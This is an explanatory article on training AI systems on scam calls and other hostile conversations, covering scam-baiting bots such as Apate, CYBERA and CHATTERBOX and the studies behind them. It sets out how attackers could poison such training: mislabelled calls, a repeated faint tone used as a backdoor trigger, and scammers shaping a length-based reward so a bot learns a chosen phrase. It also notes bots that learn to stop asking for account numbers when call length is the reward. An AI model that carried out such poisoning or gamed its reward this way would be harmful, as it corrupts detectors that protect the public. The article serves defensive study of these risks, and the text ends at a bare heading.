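# Training AI on scam calls and other hostile conversations

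## How an AI system trains on hostile conversations

Some AI systems learn from people who were trying to cheat, abuse or manipulate them. Spam filters have learned from spammers' messages for decades. Chatbots have learned from trolls, and companies now use AI systems to talk to telephone scammers, then train other AI systems on the recordings. These records show how hostile people behave when they believe the exchange is real. But because hostile people supply part of every record, someone who guesses that an AI system will learn from a conversation can try to corrupt what it learns.

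Apate, an Australian company whose bots pose as gullible people, has published a conversation with a caller who claims to work for NBN, Australia's broadband network. According to a Vietnamese news report, *AI giả làm nạn nhân, giăng bẫy ngược kẻ lừa đảo* (2026), the caller announces a fault on the line and takes the customer, a bot playing a woman who is bad with computers, through some checks on her equipment. The bot does as the caller asks, but it also keeps asking questions, complains about download speeds and digresses into personal stories. The caller then wants it to install AnyDesk, a remote-control program that scammers often use to take over a victim's computer. The call lasts about six minutes and earns the caller nothing. Apate can use the recording to develop its own models, as Inc. Russia reported in October 2026 that it does with its bots' conversations with scammers.

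The fake technician is the attacker, meaning the person or AI on the hostile side of a conversation. The responding system is the AI that talks to the attacker. It is called an AI victim if it poses as a person who might fall for a scam. The third party is the learning system, an AI that doesn't speak on the call but that a developer later trains on the record. It can be a separate model, such as a detector that warns a phone company's customers, or a new version of the responding system.

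### From recording to release

To train on the NBN call, a developer first stores it as a log, a record of the conversation's text or audio, its length, its outcome and any label. *AI Aunty*, a Singapore government project with a similar bot, collects the audio, a transcript and metadata such as any personal information that came up, and can use all this to refine the bot's prompt. Refining the prompt changes the instructions the model receives before a call, whereas training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

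The label identifies an example's category for the learning system. The NBN call could be labeled "scam" or, more narrowly, "remote-access scam". A person can listen to the call and choose the label, or a program can assign it based on circumstances. For example, if a phone number exists only to attract scammers, the developer may label every call to it a scam. This takes little effort, but it mislabels calls from people who misdialed.

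The developer then selects which calls to train on, probably dropping copies and calls that broke off after four seconds. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies recommend removing statistically odd examples before training, because corrupted ones may stand out. But the first recordings of a new scam will look odd too, so following this advice could remove the calls the developer most wants to keep.

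Training adjusts the model's parameters so that its output better fits the selected examples. The developer then tests the model on calls from outside the training set. For a detector, the developer counts false positives, which are harmless calls that it flags, and false negatives, which are scam calls that it passes as harmless. If twenty scammers in one call centre read from the same script, near-copies of it can end up in both the training calls and the test calls, and the test score will then be too high. The NSA and its partners advise repeating the tests each time new data or user feedback enters a model.

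The process starts again after release. Scammers find that their old lines fail and try others, which the developer also records. Attackers can exploit this cycle. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reviews several real incidents in which attackers struck after the first release, counting on further updates. In one, somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples from one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, to make the service misclassify that family.

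### What the learning system learns to do

The same six minutes can become four quite different kinds of training example.

A system that recognises scams takes the whole call, or its first minute, as input and must produce the label. Spam filters work this way, and so do safety classifiers, the models that flag harmful messages to or from an AI system. A system that replies to scammers takes everything up to the request for AnyDesk as input and must produce something like the AI victim's next line.

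Text prediction needs no labels. At each point in the transcript, the model predicts what comes next, whoever is speaking. It therefore practises predicting the scammer's lines as much as the victim's, unless the developer excludes the scammer's lines from the prediction task.

A fourth kind of system, called a reward model, scores answers. A training example might contain two possible replies to the AnyDesk request and a note of which one a human judge preferred, and the model learns to score that reply higher. The reward model doesn't hold conversations itself, but its scores guide the training of another model, so a fault in the reward model affects that model too.

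One standard method for these tasks is fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that has already learned general patterns from a very large body of data. The developer trains the model on a smaller set of examples for one job, such as labelled scam calls, and adjusts its parameters to bring its output closer to the desired output. Because the earlier training already covered the language, a modest number of calls can change the model's behaviour considerably.

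In reinforcement learning, the model acts without being given the right answer and receives a number, called a reward, for the result. Training then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. For an AI victim, the reward could be the number of minutes the scammer stayed on the line.

Preference tuning uses people's ratings of a language model's answers to make well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. A common method is to fit a reward model to the ratings, then use its scores for reinforcement learning. The raters may be paid staff or ordinary users, and if they are ordinary users, an attacker can submit ratings too.

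### What an attacker controls

Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning attacks are hard to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over the training process. A developer who trains on hostile conversations gives attackers part of that control by design, and how much depends on the set-up.

The attacker always supplies the words on one side of the call and influences those on the other, because the AI victim responds to what it hears. For example, the fake technician could mention a particular repair firm in every call and prompt the AI victim to repeat the name.

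The developer usually decides how each call is labeled. If the people who received the calls label them instead, a scammer's accomplices can answer a few hundred of his calls and report them all as safe. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "clean-label poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker supplies examples but cannot set their labels. A phone line that automatically labels every call a "scam" is vulnerable to this. A caller could read a real bank's fraud warning to it word for word, and after enough such calls a detector trained on them may start to flag the bank's own warnings.

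When the outcome of a conversation serves as the reward, the attacker can influence what the AI system learns. In 2023, Macquarie University's *Scamming the scammers* described early Apate bots as continually learning to drag calls out, with time on the line as their main objective. Scammers decide when to hang up. If they all did so as soon as a bot asked for a bank account number, a bot that learned from call length would learn to stop asking, even though the account number is among the most useful things it could obtain.

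The number of calls an attacker can make matters because it affects the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker has corrupted. Fifty corrupted calls are 5% of a thousand but only 0.005% of a million. Software can make far more calls in a day than a human scammer can. Apate's founder said in Marketplace's *How AI chatbots are turning the tables on scammers* that a minority of callers were already bots, and that the company's own bots detect them immediately. The company keeps some of those conversations going to gather intelligence. If it also trained on them, whoever runs the calling bots could supply corrupted examples in bulk.

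Attackers also influence which conversations get recorded. The Macquarie team spread its bait numbers across websites and spam apps, which made it more likely to record scammers who collect numbers there. GSMA's *Apate.ai use case* (2025) describes a pilot in which the operator TPG Telecom diverted high-risk calls to the bots. A system trained on such recordings gets no examples from scammers careful enough to make their calls look low-risk.

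### Poisoning, evasion and ordinary error

Data poisoning means placing examples or labels in training data so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. Evasion means getting past a finished system without changing what it learned. A scammer who says "our support tool" because a detector reacts to the word "AnyDesk" is evading. If the developer records that call, labels it correctly and trains on it, the detector improves. If an attacker planted the same call in the training data with a "safe" label, that would be data poisoning. Developers sometimes generate evasive examples themselves and train on them with the correct labels, which is called adversarial training.

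A conversation is therefore not poisoned merely because a criminal took part in it. The NBN caller lied to get into a computer, and a detector should learn from those lies.

Vassilev and colleagues sort poisoning by its effect. Availability poisoning lowers the model's overall performance. A detector trained on enough mislabelled calls flags so many harmless ones that the phone company switches it off. Developers can usually notice this attack because the ordinary performance figures drop.

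Targeted poisoning changes the output only for chosen cases, such as calls that mention one bank or one person, so the overall test score may barely change. The taxonomy describes these attacks as notoriously difficult to defend against.

A backdoor is a learned fault that shows only when a chosen signal is present. A scammer might play the same faint tone in many calls that end up labelled "safe", and later play it during a real scam so that the detector lets the call through. This requires access to both the training data and the system in use, which a scammer may well have. The taxonomy cites an experiment in which researchers added an unnoticeable sound to live speech as a trigger, but they optimised the sound together with the model during training, which an outside caller could not do.

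Honest mistakes can damage training data much as deliberate poisoning does. A tired annotator might label a genuine call from a bank as a scam, or a transcription program might garble a key sentence. The NSA and its partners treat unintentional errors as a separate risk. Random errors tend to scatter across the data, while a poisoner places them where they help the attack. A cluster of wrong labels that all favour one type of caller may therefore be a sign of poisoning, although badly worded instructions to annotators also produce clusters.

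Scammers also change their methods for ordinary reasons, such as a new tax rule, a new payment app, or a script that stopped working. Old training data then no longer matches new calls, a problem engineers call data drift. It seems to affect detectors fine-tuned for the job most. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) found that general language models handled unseen scams better than fine-tuned models did.

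Retraining on fresh calls is the usual way to correct for drift, but it also gives attackers a chance to influence what the system learns. The NSA guidance says that, as a rule of thumb, gradual change in a system's performance points to drift and abrupt change points to an attack. This rule looks weak for scam calls, because a new script can spread through call centres in a week and a patient attacker can go slowly. Vassilev and colleagues describe a slow attack on detectors in industrial plants, which operators retrain to keep up with gradual changes in sensor readings. An attacker who imitates faulty sensors during the retraining period can teach the detector to ignore a later attack.

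### Why developers want real calls

Many developers avoid much of this trouble by staging the calls. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes one collection in which AI agents play both sides, a caller who may or may not be a scammer and an innocent receiver with one of eight personalities. Developers often have little choice, because real scam calls are private conversations and evidence of crimes, and the law restricts their release almost everywhere, as *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic Chinese calls, points out.

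*TeleAntiFraud-28k* (2025) trained a model only on synthetic calls, which raised its accuracy on real calls from 31.55% to 73.69%. The trained model caught 93% of the real frauds, but about a third of its alarms were false.

Korean recordings show the gap between staged and real scam calls most clearly. In *Comparing Self-Supervised and Domain-Invariant Features for Cross-Domain Voice Phishing Detection*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 406 recordings of professional actors reading scam scripts and 406 harmless financial consultations. They then tested the detectors on 406 real criminal calls and as many harmless ones. Their best detector used HuBERT, a general speech model, to turn each recording into numbers for a simple classifier. With no real scam calls in its training set, it caught 41.4% of the real scams. After the researchers added five, it caught 99.3% and missed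 three.

Acting probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The actors spoke in a studio and the criminals on the telephone, so the sound of the line may account for part of it. The five added calls were all scams, with no real harmless calls to balance them, so the detector may have partly learned to treat the sound of a certain kind of line as a sign of fraud. False positives did rise, from about 2 to about 47 of the 406 harmless calls, based on the precision figures in Lee and colleagues' paper. A different detector, based on four acoustic features, did better without real calls in its training set, but the researchers had used real calls to choose the features.

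Five calls made up about 0.6% of that training set. The added calls were genuine and correctly labelled, and nobody was trying to poison the data. Still, the result gives some idea of how much a few examples can change a detector when they are the only ones of their kind.

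## Apate: AI victims that learn from scam callers

Apate, whose bot took the NBN call, began with a scam call to its founder. Dali Kaafar, who heads the Cyber Security Hub at Macquarie University in Sydney, was having lunch with his family when the scammer called. He played a confused victim to amuse his children and kept the scammer talking for 44 minutes. The next day he asked a handful of PhD students how software could do the same, according to Johnston (2025), in *Sydney start-up’s AI bots turn tables on phone scammers*.

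The team first looked for patterns in recorded scam calls (more than 100, according to Thomson Reuters). By June 2023 its bots were answering live calls. Macquarie University reported that the calls lasted five minutes on average, while the target was 40 minutes. The project became a company in 2024, and its customers include Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, and the phone company TPG Telecom.

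### How a call reaches a bot

Some scammers dial the bots directly. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank deploys AI bots with Aussie accents to trap scammers* describes how the bank's system includes a network of phone numbers that exist only for scammers to find.

The calls that TPG diverts are less certain to be scams, because the callers have dialled real customers. The label "scam" is only as accurate as TPG's detection rules. According to GSMA, the phone industry's trade association, TPG also uses information from the bots' calls to refine those rules. Because the rules help determine which calls the bots receive, a kind of scam that the rules miss today may stay missing from the diverted calls.

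Inc. Russia reported that the bots also search forums, investment groups and social networks for suspicious activity and start text conversations under invented names. A customer can also give the bots a specific task, such as getting a scammer's bank account number or cryptocurrency wallet address.

### What Apate says about training

The Macquarie team trained its early chatbots on recordings of real scam calls, scam emails and chat logs from social media. It then had the bots compete. Kaafar told Johnston that the team would instruct the bots that "a good performance means a very long duration of conversation with each ...". A bot that fell below average would analyse its own performance and learn from it, which Kaafar described as a reinforcement learning concept.

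That could mean reinforcement learning, or the developer could show a language model the record of its short calls and ask it to try something else, without any training. Attackers can influence both methods, but a bad lesson is much easier to delete from a prompt than from a model's parameters.

By October 2026 Apate was combining frontier models, the most capable general models on the market, with models it had fine-tuned itself. Inc. Russia doesn't report which of these models learns from which recordings.

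Apate says its bots have held 17 years of conversation. The company's staff of about 20 would need almost four years of full-time work to listen to it all, so if Apate trains on more than a small sample, software must choose or check most of the labels.

### Testing the company's figures

Apate told TechCrunch in October 2026 that its bots had held 2.5 million conversations and used up 17 years of scammers' time, figures that Gulf News repeated. That is an average of about 3.6 minutes per conversation.

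In the same month, Kaafar told Wired that conversations usually last more than two hours, according to Infobae's *Empresa crea 350.000 bots de inteligencia artificial para engañar a estafadores* (2026). That can't be true of the conversations as a whole. Seventeen years is only enough time for about 75,000 two-hour conversations, or 3% of the total, even if the rest took no time. Kaafar may have been thinking of text chats, which can last an afternoon, or of conversations that got past the opening.

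The calls from TPG were shorter still. GSMA's case study reports more than 280,000 diverted calls and more than 100 days of wasted time, or roughly half a minute per call. The longest lasted 54 minutes. In January 2025 Kaafar told Marketplace that conversations of 20 to 27 minutes happened very often. But if the total was close to 100 days, fewer than 3% of the TPG calls can have lasted 20 minutes or more.

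Many scammers presumably hang up on anyone who doesn't sound promising, so a short call doesn't necessarily mean the bot did badly. But short calls limit what a system can learn from the logs. In half a minute, a scammer may give a false name and mention a suspicious purchase, and the request for money usually comes later. A model trained on a random sample of such calls would have few examples of how scams end.

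The published counts of TPG calls differ, but they rise over time. GSMA and Johnston both gave 280,000 in October 2025. The Australian's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave more than 435,000 in December, attributing them to Vodafone, TPG's mobile brand. Apate's co-founder Brad Joffe gave almost 590,000 in October 2026. These figures most likely come from one running total. If so, the pace dropped sharply, because the total rose by about 155,000 in the last weeks of 2025 and by about the same number in the following ten months. The October 2025 figure may have been out of date when it appeared, which would explain part of the apparent drop.

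The number of bots has also grown, from "thousands" in 2025 to 350,000 in Infobae's article. In June 2025, Commonwealth Bank described its bots as "profiles" (CommBank, 2025), so the 350,000 are probably invented people, each with an age, an accent and a manner, rather than separately trained models.

An Apate representative cited a 76% fall in scam losses at Commonwealth Bank, a customer, but Inc. Russia noted that the bank had not credited the fall to Apate alone. Apate's share of the fall looks small, given the dates. In August, CommBank (2025) compared losses in the second half of its 2025 financial year, January to June 2025, with their peak in the second half of 2022. The bank had tested the bots the year before but did not announce them until June 2025.

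Finextra's *CommBank halves customer scam losses* reports that CommBank's losses had already halved in the 2024 financial year. The bank credited customer education, work with other companies and new tools, including one that checks whether an account belongs to the person the customer means to pay. CommBank (2026) attributes a more recent fall of over 20% in fraud losses to AI that monitors more than 20 million payments a day, and lists its partnership with Apate separately.

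GSMA's case study reports an estimated $7.6 million in prevented losses at TPG, or about $27 per diverted call. The estimate is based on a method from Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre rather than a count of people who would otherwise have lost money.

In a small test, two Wired reporters posed as scammers and talked to a demonstration bot. One played a confused friend called Lucy and the other played her financial adviser, Mickey. After six minutes they had not persuaded the bot to invest in cryptocurrency. According to Infobae, it was realistically suspicious but left enough openings to keep them trying. The test suggests that the bots can hold a convincing conversation for a few minutes, though the reporters knew they were talking to a machine and had nothing to lose by continuing.

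### Call length as a reward

Call length is an attractive reward because a computer can measure it exactly, at no cost, on every call. Kaafar argues that longer calls are useful because a scammer who is talking to a bot is not talking to a victim. The effects described here on what a bot would learn from this reward are inferences from how reinforcement learning works, not findings about Apate's bots.

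Suppose the average call lasts 3.6 minutes and one bot keeps a scammer on the line for 20. Training makes what the bot said in that call more likely, including remarks that did nothing to prolong it. The call may have run long because the scammer was new to the job or had left the phone on the desk. Over thousands of calls such accidents tend to average out, but if most calls are very short, a few long ones have a large influence.

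Scammers could exploit Apate's training on call length. Suppose a bot sometimes uses a phrase that people rarely use. Scammers who recognise it could stay on the line whenever they hear it, long enough that the bot learns to say it more often. Later they could hang up as soon as they hear the phrase and lose almost no time to bots. They would need to make many calls and to know, or guess, how Apate trains its bots.

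Even without an attack, longer calls may not reduce the number of victims. Kaafar told Wired that each minute a scammer spends with a bot probably saves hundreds or thousands of potential victims, because scam gangs use automatic diallers. At a hundred people a minute, 17 years of calls would save almost 900 million people, more than thirty times the population of Australia. "Potential victims" must therefore mean people who might have received a call, few of whom would have lost anything.

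If every minute had occupied a human scammer, 17 years of conversation would equal a year's full-time work for about 75 people. C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026) describes criminal compounds, mainly in Southeast Asia, that house hundreds of thousands of scammers, so wasting scammers' time is unlikely to do much damage to the trade by itself. If the bots make a large difference, it is probably by collecting information, such as an account number that a bank can block before a real customer sends money to it.

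A reward for length doesn't encourage a bot to find such things out, but Apate doesn't seem to rely on length alone. Kaafar told Marketplace that the bots also compete to obtain information that is new each time. This is closer to what a bank needs, but a bot would also score well if a scammer made up a different account number on every call. If he gave an innocent person's account number, the bank might freeze the account. A developer could guard against these problems by rewarding only details that another source confirms, such as a report from a real victim.

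Macquarie researchers, including Kaafar, have tested a broader score in simulation. In *Game of Phones*, Basta, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) used the same language model to play both the AI victim and a scammer who wants the name, number, expiry date and security code on a card. Before each reply, the victim system picked one of ten tactics, such as delaying, asking questions back or inventing information. It had access to the scores from the current conversation and the previous 20, but its parameters never changed.

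The scammer's score after turn *t*, out of a maximum of 50 turns, was

1/(1 − *F*) + 5(1 − e^(−0.15*r*)) − 5*t*/50 + *W*

*F* is the share of the card details the scammer has obtained, and *r* is the number of other personal details. *W* is 15 if he hangs up early, 100 if he gets all the card details, and zero otherwise. The first term is 2 when he has half the card details, 4 when he has three quarters, and 100, the cap the researchers set, when he has them all. It rises this way because incomplete card details are nearly worthless. The AI victim's score was the negative of the scammer's.

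Call length has little weight in this formula. The scammer loses only 5 points if the call lasts the full 50 turns, but gains 15 for hanging up, whether on turn 3 or turn 49. The AI victim therefore learns mainly to keep the scammer from hanging up early or getting a complete card.

The researchers compared the results with those of an earlier system, described in *Bot Wars Evolved* (Basta, Atkins and Kaafar, 2025). That system's AI victim had instructions to prolong the conversation and reveal as little as possible, but it received no scores.

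| Model | Average turns, instructions only | Average turns, with scores | Full card details given, instructions only | Full card details given, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 35 | 38% | 11% |
| DeepSeek | 23 | 42 | 49% | 13% |
| Mixtral | 21 | 29 | 42% | 24% |

With GPT-4, conversations lasted 35 turns under both systems, but one system gave away a complete set of card details more than three times as often as the other. A reward for length would have scored the two systems equally. The card details were supposed to be fake, but a scammer who has a full set can try the card, see it fail and move on.

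The comparison is rough because the researchers estimated the older figures from published charts and tables, the two systems faced different scams, and the newer study used a larger version of Mixtral. It is fairly good evidence that conversation length and disclosure don't always rise together, but much weaker evidence of how much the scores helped.

### When the scammer is also a bot

The argument for wasting scammers' time assumes that a person is at the other end. In January 2025 Kaafar said that scammers' bots were still a minority of callers. In October he told Johnston that scammers were slowly starting to use bots against the public. He has called bots talking to bots a "perfect situation", because it would take people out of the conversation.

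This seems too hopeful. A human scammer can hold only one conversation at a time, but a program can run thousands at once. If a scam bot spends an hour with an AI victim, its owner pays for some computing and call charges, but other copies of the bot can still ring real people. AI victims would protect the public in this way only if they answered most scam calls or made each call too expensive for the scammer.

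Criminals can easily buy the tools. C4ADS describes companies that advertise AI for deceiving people and hiding one's identity, sell it over Telegram and accept cryptocurrency. Inc. Russia cites FBI figures of more than 22,000 complaints about crimes involving AI in 2025, with reported losses of about $893 million. The figures cover faked voices and images as well as chatbots, so they don't measure how many calls were automated.

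Scam bots would also distort a reward for call length. A bot doesn't get bored or angry, and it may never hang up unless its owner sets a limit. More and more of the longest calls would then be between two machines, and an AI victim trained on length would learn whatever keeps a bot talking. Apate says it recognises scam bots immediately, so it could exclude those calls from the reward and still use them for intelligence.

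### What a model learns from two machines

When machines produced both sides of a logged conversation, the scammer's half may still be useful for training a scam detector. If criminals actually use the scammer bot, its words are real examples of what future victims will hear, and a detector should learn them.

The AI victim's half of the conversation is more of a problem. If a bot like Apate's is in every scam call in the training set and none of the harmless ones, the detector can get a perfect score by recognising the bot. It would then fail on calls to real people. This is an inference from how classifiers learn. The simplest precaution is to train the detector on only the caller's words.

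The situation is worse when a developer also invents the scammer, because then no criminal has contributed anything. In *Bot Wars Evolved*, Basta and colleagues generated 3,200 such conversations and compared them with 338 transcripts from people who bait scammers on YouTube, totaling 179 hours. GPT-4 rated the AI victims' naturalness at 2.84 to 3.0 out of 3, but the AI scammers' at only 1.23 to 2.29. The AI scammers also repeated themselves more.

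Other differences would be hard to notice without the real calls. In refund scams, human scammers asked for financial information in 78% of the transcripts, while with most models the AI scammers asked for it in every conversation. Human baiters played women in 63% of refund calls, but when DeepSeek played both sides, it produced no female victims in three of the four kinds of scam. The YouTube calls involved real scammers but are not typical either, because the baiters were performing for an audience.

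*Game of Phones* shows that the choice of model strongly affects the conversation. When DeepSeek played the scammer, it offered reassurance in 64% of its turns. GPT-4 did so in 22%, and tended to keep up the pressure instead. A detector trained on DeepSeek's scammers might mostly learn to detect reassurance.

The same problem affects the paper's main measure of learning. Basta and colleagues calculated a Nash equilibrium for each model, which is a pair of strategies, one for each player, where neither player could do better by changing only its own. Here a strategy is a mix of tactics, each used with a certain probability. The AI victims' actual choices were 28.9% to 79.7% closer to the equilibrium than random choices. But the researchers calculated each equilibrium from the 100 games that the model had played against itself, so a victim that gets closer to it has become better at handling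 a scammer played by the same model. The researchers list trials with human scammers as future work.

Repeating the process may do lasting damage. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one, for several generations. The output got steadily worse, until a prompt about medieval churches produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers call this decline model collapse.

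When models train on calls generated by earlier models, rare tricks disappear first. Suppose one scam call in a thousand uses some unusual trick, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates a thousand calls. There is about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) that none of them contains the trick, which would leave the next model with no example to learn from. This is a serious loss for a scam detector, because rare tricks are often the new ones.

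The result depends on discarding the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each round, the decline was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer, Dey and colleagues (2024) argued that developers usually add new data to old data rather than replace it. In their experiments, models got worse when each generation's text replaced the last, but largely stopped getting worse when they kept the original data and added the new text to it.

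The practical lesson for a company such as Apate is to keep its early recordings of human scammers and to label which side of each later call was a machine. Collapse in the strict sense seems unlikely while real criminals keep calling. The greater danger is that the human share of the data shrinks unnoticed. Y Combinator's *BeeSafe AI* describes a company that trains models on its own bots' conversations with attackers and calls the resulting dataset "real attacker behavior". As scammers automate, more of that behaviour will come from other people's language models.

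### Innocent callers and criminal imitators

Richard Buckland, a professor of cybercrime at the University of New South Wales, has warned that phone companies may divert innocent callers to the bots and that criminals may train AI on the same methods.

Apate and TPG have a safeguard against the first mistake Buckland describes. GSMA's case study describes a "false positive escape", which restores a wrongly diverted call in under 20 seconds. Until then, a doctor's receptionist may be talking to a machine that is pretending to be the patient. The case study reports 98% accuracy in detecting scam traffic, but even a small error rate can affect many people when most calls are harmless. A scammer could also exploit the escape by working out what makes the system classify a caller as genuine, then saying it in the first few seconds to get through to the customer.

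Kaafar says criminal bots would make Apate's technology more necessary. As a precaution, his colleagues at Macquarie withheld the instructions for their simulated scammers and left the dialogue text out of the data they released. They also write in *Game of Phones* that tricks that work on their bots would probably fail on real people, because the bots are trying to waste time and don't respond to psychological pressure as people do.

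These precautions cover only the researchers' own material. Scammers can also record their calls with Apate's bots, which gives them the same conversations. With enough recordings, a gang could train a program to recognise AI victims within a few seconds and hang up, so that its human staff spend their time on real people. The gang could also train a scam bot on the AI victims' lines, although the bot would be learning from calls in which the victim never pays.

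## What real scam conversations contain: two research deployments

Apate's figures show how long its bots keep scammers talking but include little about what the scammers say. Two research papers from 2025 look more closely at scams conducted in writing, which can last for weeks.

*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) analyses five months of email between scammers and an AI system posing as victims. The system belongs to CYBERA, which gathers details of the bank accounts that scammers use. The evaluation isn't independent, because CYBERA (2025) lists Siadati as one of its researchers. The other system, CHATTERBOX, comes from the University of California San Diego and deals with scammers who befriend their victims before scamming them.

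### Five months of email

CYBERA collected scammers' addresses from spam traps (mailboxes set up to attract spam) and from other scam-baiting projects. The AI victim wrote first, under one of ten invented identities, and a ChatGPT model drafted each reply. For 120 days a human operator checked every draft for safety but sent it unchanged. For another 34 days operators could also edit the drafts. In all, the system started 2,638 conversations, which produced 18,797 messages.

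| Measure | What it divides by what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reply rate | Conversations the scammer answered, by all conversations started | 1,285 of 2,638 (48.7%) |
| Disclosure rate, all conversations | Conversations in which the scammer gave payment details, by all conversations started | 466 of 2,638 (17.7%) |
| Disclosure rate, answered conversations | Conversations in which the scammer gave payment details, by those the scammer answered | 31.7% |
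| Acceptance rate | Drafts that operators sent unchanged, by drafts they reviewed in the 34 days when they could edit | 1,905 of 2,760 (69.0%) |

The payment details were mostly for mule accounts, bank accounts that criminals use to receive and move stolen money. Half of the disclosures came within 3.3 days and eight messages. About half of the addresses that never replied had already stopped working when the AI victim wrote to them, so roughly two thirds of the working addresses replied.

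In their summary, Siadati and colleagues give a disclosure rate of about 32%, which leaves out scammers who never replied. That rate doesn't match their other figures: the 466 successes are 31.7% of 1,468 conversations, but the paper reports only 1,285 answered conversations, which would make the rate 36.3%.

The discrepancy comes entirely from the 120 days without editing, and it affects one of the paper's conclusions. Siadati and colleagues reported that human editing slightly improved the disclosure rate, from 30.9% to 34.0% of answered conversations. But their own count of 891 answered conversations in the unedited period puts that period's rate at 37.3%, so editing no longer looks helpful. Across all conversations started, the rates are almost the same, at 17.8% without editing and 17.3% with it.

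Disclosures came faster with editing, after an average of 3.8 days instead of 8.9. But the editing period was much shorter, so slow disclosures may have had less time to appear in the data.

### CHATTERBOX and the slow scam

In a scam known as pig butchering, the scammer spends weeks or months befriending someone, often romantically, before bringing up an investment. The name refers to fattening a pig before slaughter. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues built CHATTERBOX, described in *Victim as a Service* (2025), because they knew of no collection of complete transcripts of such scams.

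CHATTERBOX has 37 personas, or invented people, with accounts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky. Software regularly checks the accounts for messages. On about 15% of these checks, it also likes or reposts popular content, follows a suggested account or joins a group, which makes the persona look active and helps people find it. The personas never write to anyone first, but they follow back anyone who follows them so that these followers can send them private messages. A human reads each new approach and decides whether to answer it with a stock greeting.

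To keep a persona consistent, the system gives the language model a full biography with every request, including the persona's age, city, job, family and finances. The instructions also call for a lonely, trusting manner, short sentences and imperfect grammar. Each message includes the persona's local time, because in early trials the model said good morning in the evening.

Scammers demand certain steps before they bring up money, and CHATTERBOX has a routine for each:

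- **Moving to a private app.** The AI victim asks which apps the scammer uses, gets at least one contact detail, and then insists on WhatsApp, with an excuse such as a forgotten password. It asks for the scammer's number instead of giving its own, because several personas share each WhatsApp account.
- **Sending a selfie.** The researchers replaced the face in a real photograph with a synthetic one, then generated more pictures of the same invented person. An operator approves each request and picks the picture.
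- **Paying.** The AI victim plays a beginner who wants to start small. It asks for the exact account name or wallet address, then claims that the method doesn't work, so that the scammer offers another. It refuses gift cards, because bank and cryptocurrency transfers are easier to trace.

From 7 July to 25 August 2025, 4,725 accounts contacted the personas, and CHATTERBOX held conversations with 568 of them. The researchers analysed only conversations of at least ten turns. These averaged 44 messages over 7.8 days, and the longest had 487 messages. The language model cost about two dollars a day.

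Scammers asked to change apps in 63.4% of the conversations, and about a third of the conversations moved to WhatsApp. The conversations that moved were much longer, with a median of 55 messages if they began on Bluesky and 73 if they began on Truth Social, compared with about 20 for those that stayed on the original app. Scammers asked for a selfie in 20.1% of conversations.

Scammers rarely gave payment details. They gave a cryptocurrency address in 2.9% of conversations and a Cash App account in 3.7%, typically after 70 messages or more. CYBERA had a higher disclosure rate, but it wrote to known scammers and asked where to send money, while CHATTERBOX waited for strangers to befriend it. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean that CYBERA's AI victim was better.

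The transcripts contain little of the pressure that people associate with scams. Spokoyny and colleagues used a language model to label the scammers' tactics, and it marked flattery, shared interests or similar rapport-building in 95.7% of conversations but urgency or scarcity in only 6.7%. The labeling required at least one tactic even in uncertain cases, which may have inflated the common categories. Still, a detector trained to look for threats and deadlines probably wouldn't catch most of these scams until late in the conversation.

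### Which scammers are missing

Neither set of logs is a fair sample of scammers. CYBERA could not talk to people whose email accounts had already closed. CHATTERBOX worked only in English, on two social networks, and excluded quick scams such as fake technical support. Its operators also dropped anyone whose messages didn't look like a scam. This protects innocent strangers, but a model trained on CHATTERBOX's logs learns only from scams that the operators could already recognise.

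The logs also stop before a successful scam would. In one CHATTERBOX trial, a scammer pressed the AI victim to install a fake trading app, and the researchers did not install it and ended the conversation after 28 days. A detector trained on such logs gets no examples of what scammers say after a victim pays, such as demands for a fee to release the profits.

Another gap concerns scammers who suspect a trap. In most of the longer CHATTERBOX conversations, scammers asked questions to test whether the victim was real. Some used "alaye", a codeword Nigerian scammers use to recognise one another and avoid wasting time. The AI victim asked what it meant, which was probably the right response.

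Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, simulated how such suspicion affects a conversation. Their scammer starts with a probability *p* that the other party is a real victim and updates it after each cue *s* by Bayes' rule:

new *p* = P(*s* | victim) × *p* / [P(*s* | victim) × *p* + P(*s* | AI) × (1 − *p*)]

Suppose the scammer starts out 70% sure that he is talking to a real victim, and that 5% of real victims but 20% of AI victims ask for bank details before he brings up payment. If the other party asks that early, his estimate falls to 0.035/(0.035 + 0.06), or about 37%, and he leaves if it drops far enough.

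In the simulation, when scammers had no special skill at spotting AI, an AI victim that pressed for account details got them in 22.9% of conversations, and a patient one got them in 9.9%. When the scammers were moderately better at spotting AI, the figures were 9.7% and 9.4%, so pressing no longer helped.

Scammers also differed in how soon they gave up. With an AI victim that pressed for details, cautious scammers disclosed an account in 9.9% of conversations and persistent ones in 33.1%. If a developer started equal numbers of conversations with each group and trained only on those where the scammer disclosed an account, about 77% of the training conversations would come from persistent scammers. Including the conversations without a disclosure, even very short ones, would reduce this bias.

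These figures come from a simulation, and Satyam and colleagues assumed most of its settings. They based two of the scammers' costs on CYBERA's results, so the simulation can't independently support those results.

Even deciding which conversations succeeded can be difficult. CYBERA's database marks scammers' messages that contain financial account details, and a developer could use those marks as an outcome label. But Siadati and colleagues count 466 successful conversations in one analysis, 509 in another and 33 in a third. A developer would have to find out why the counts differ before training on that label.

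### How the AI victim shapes the scammer's words

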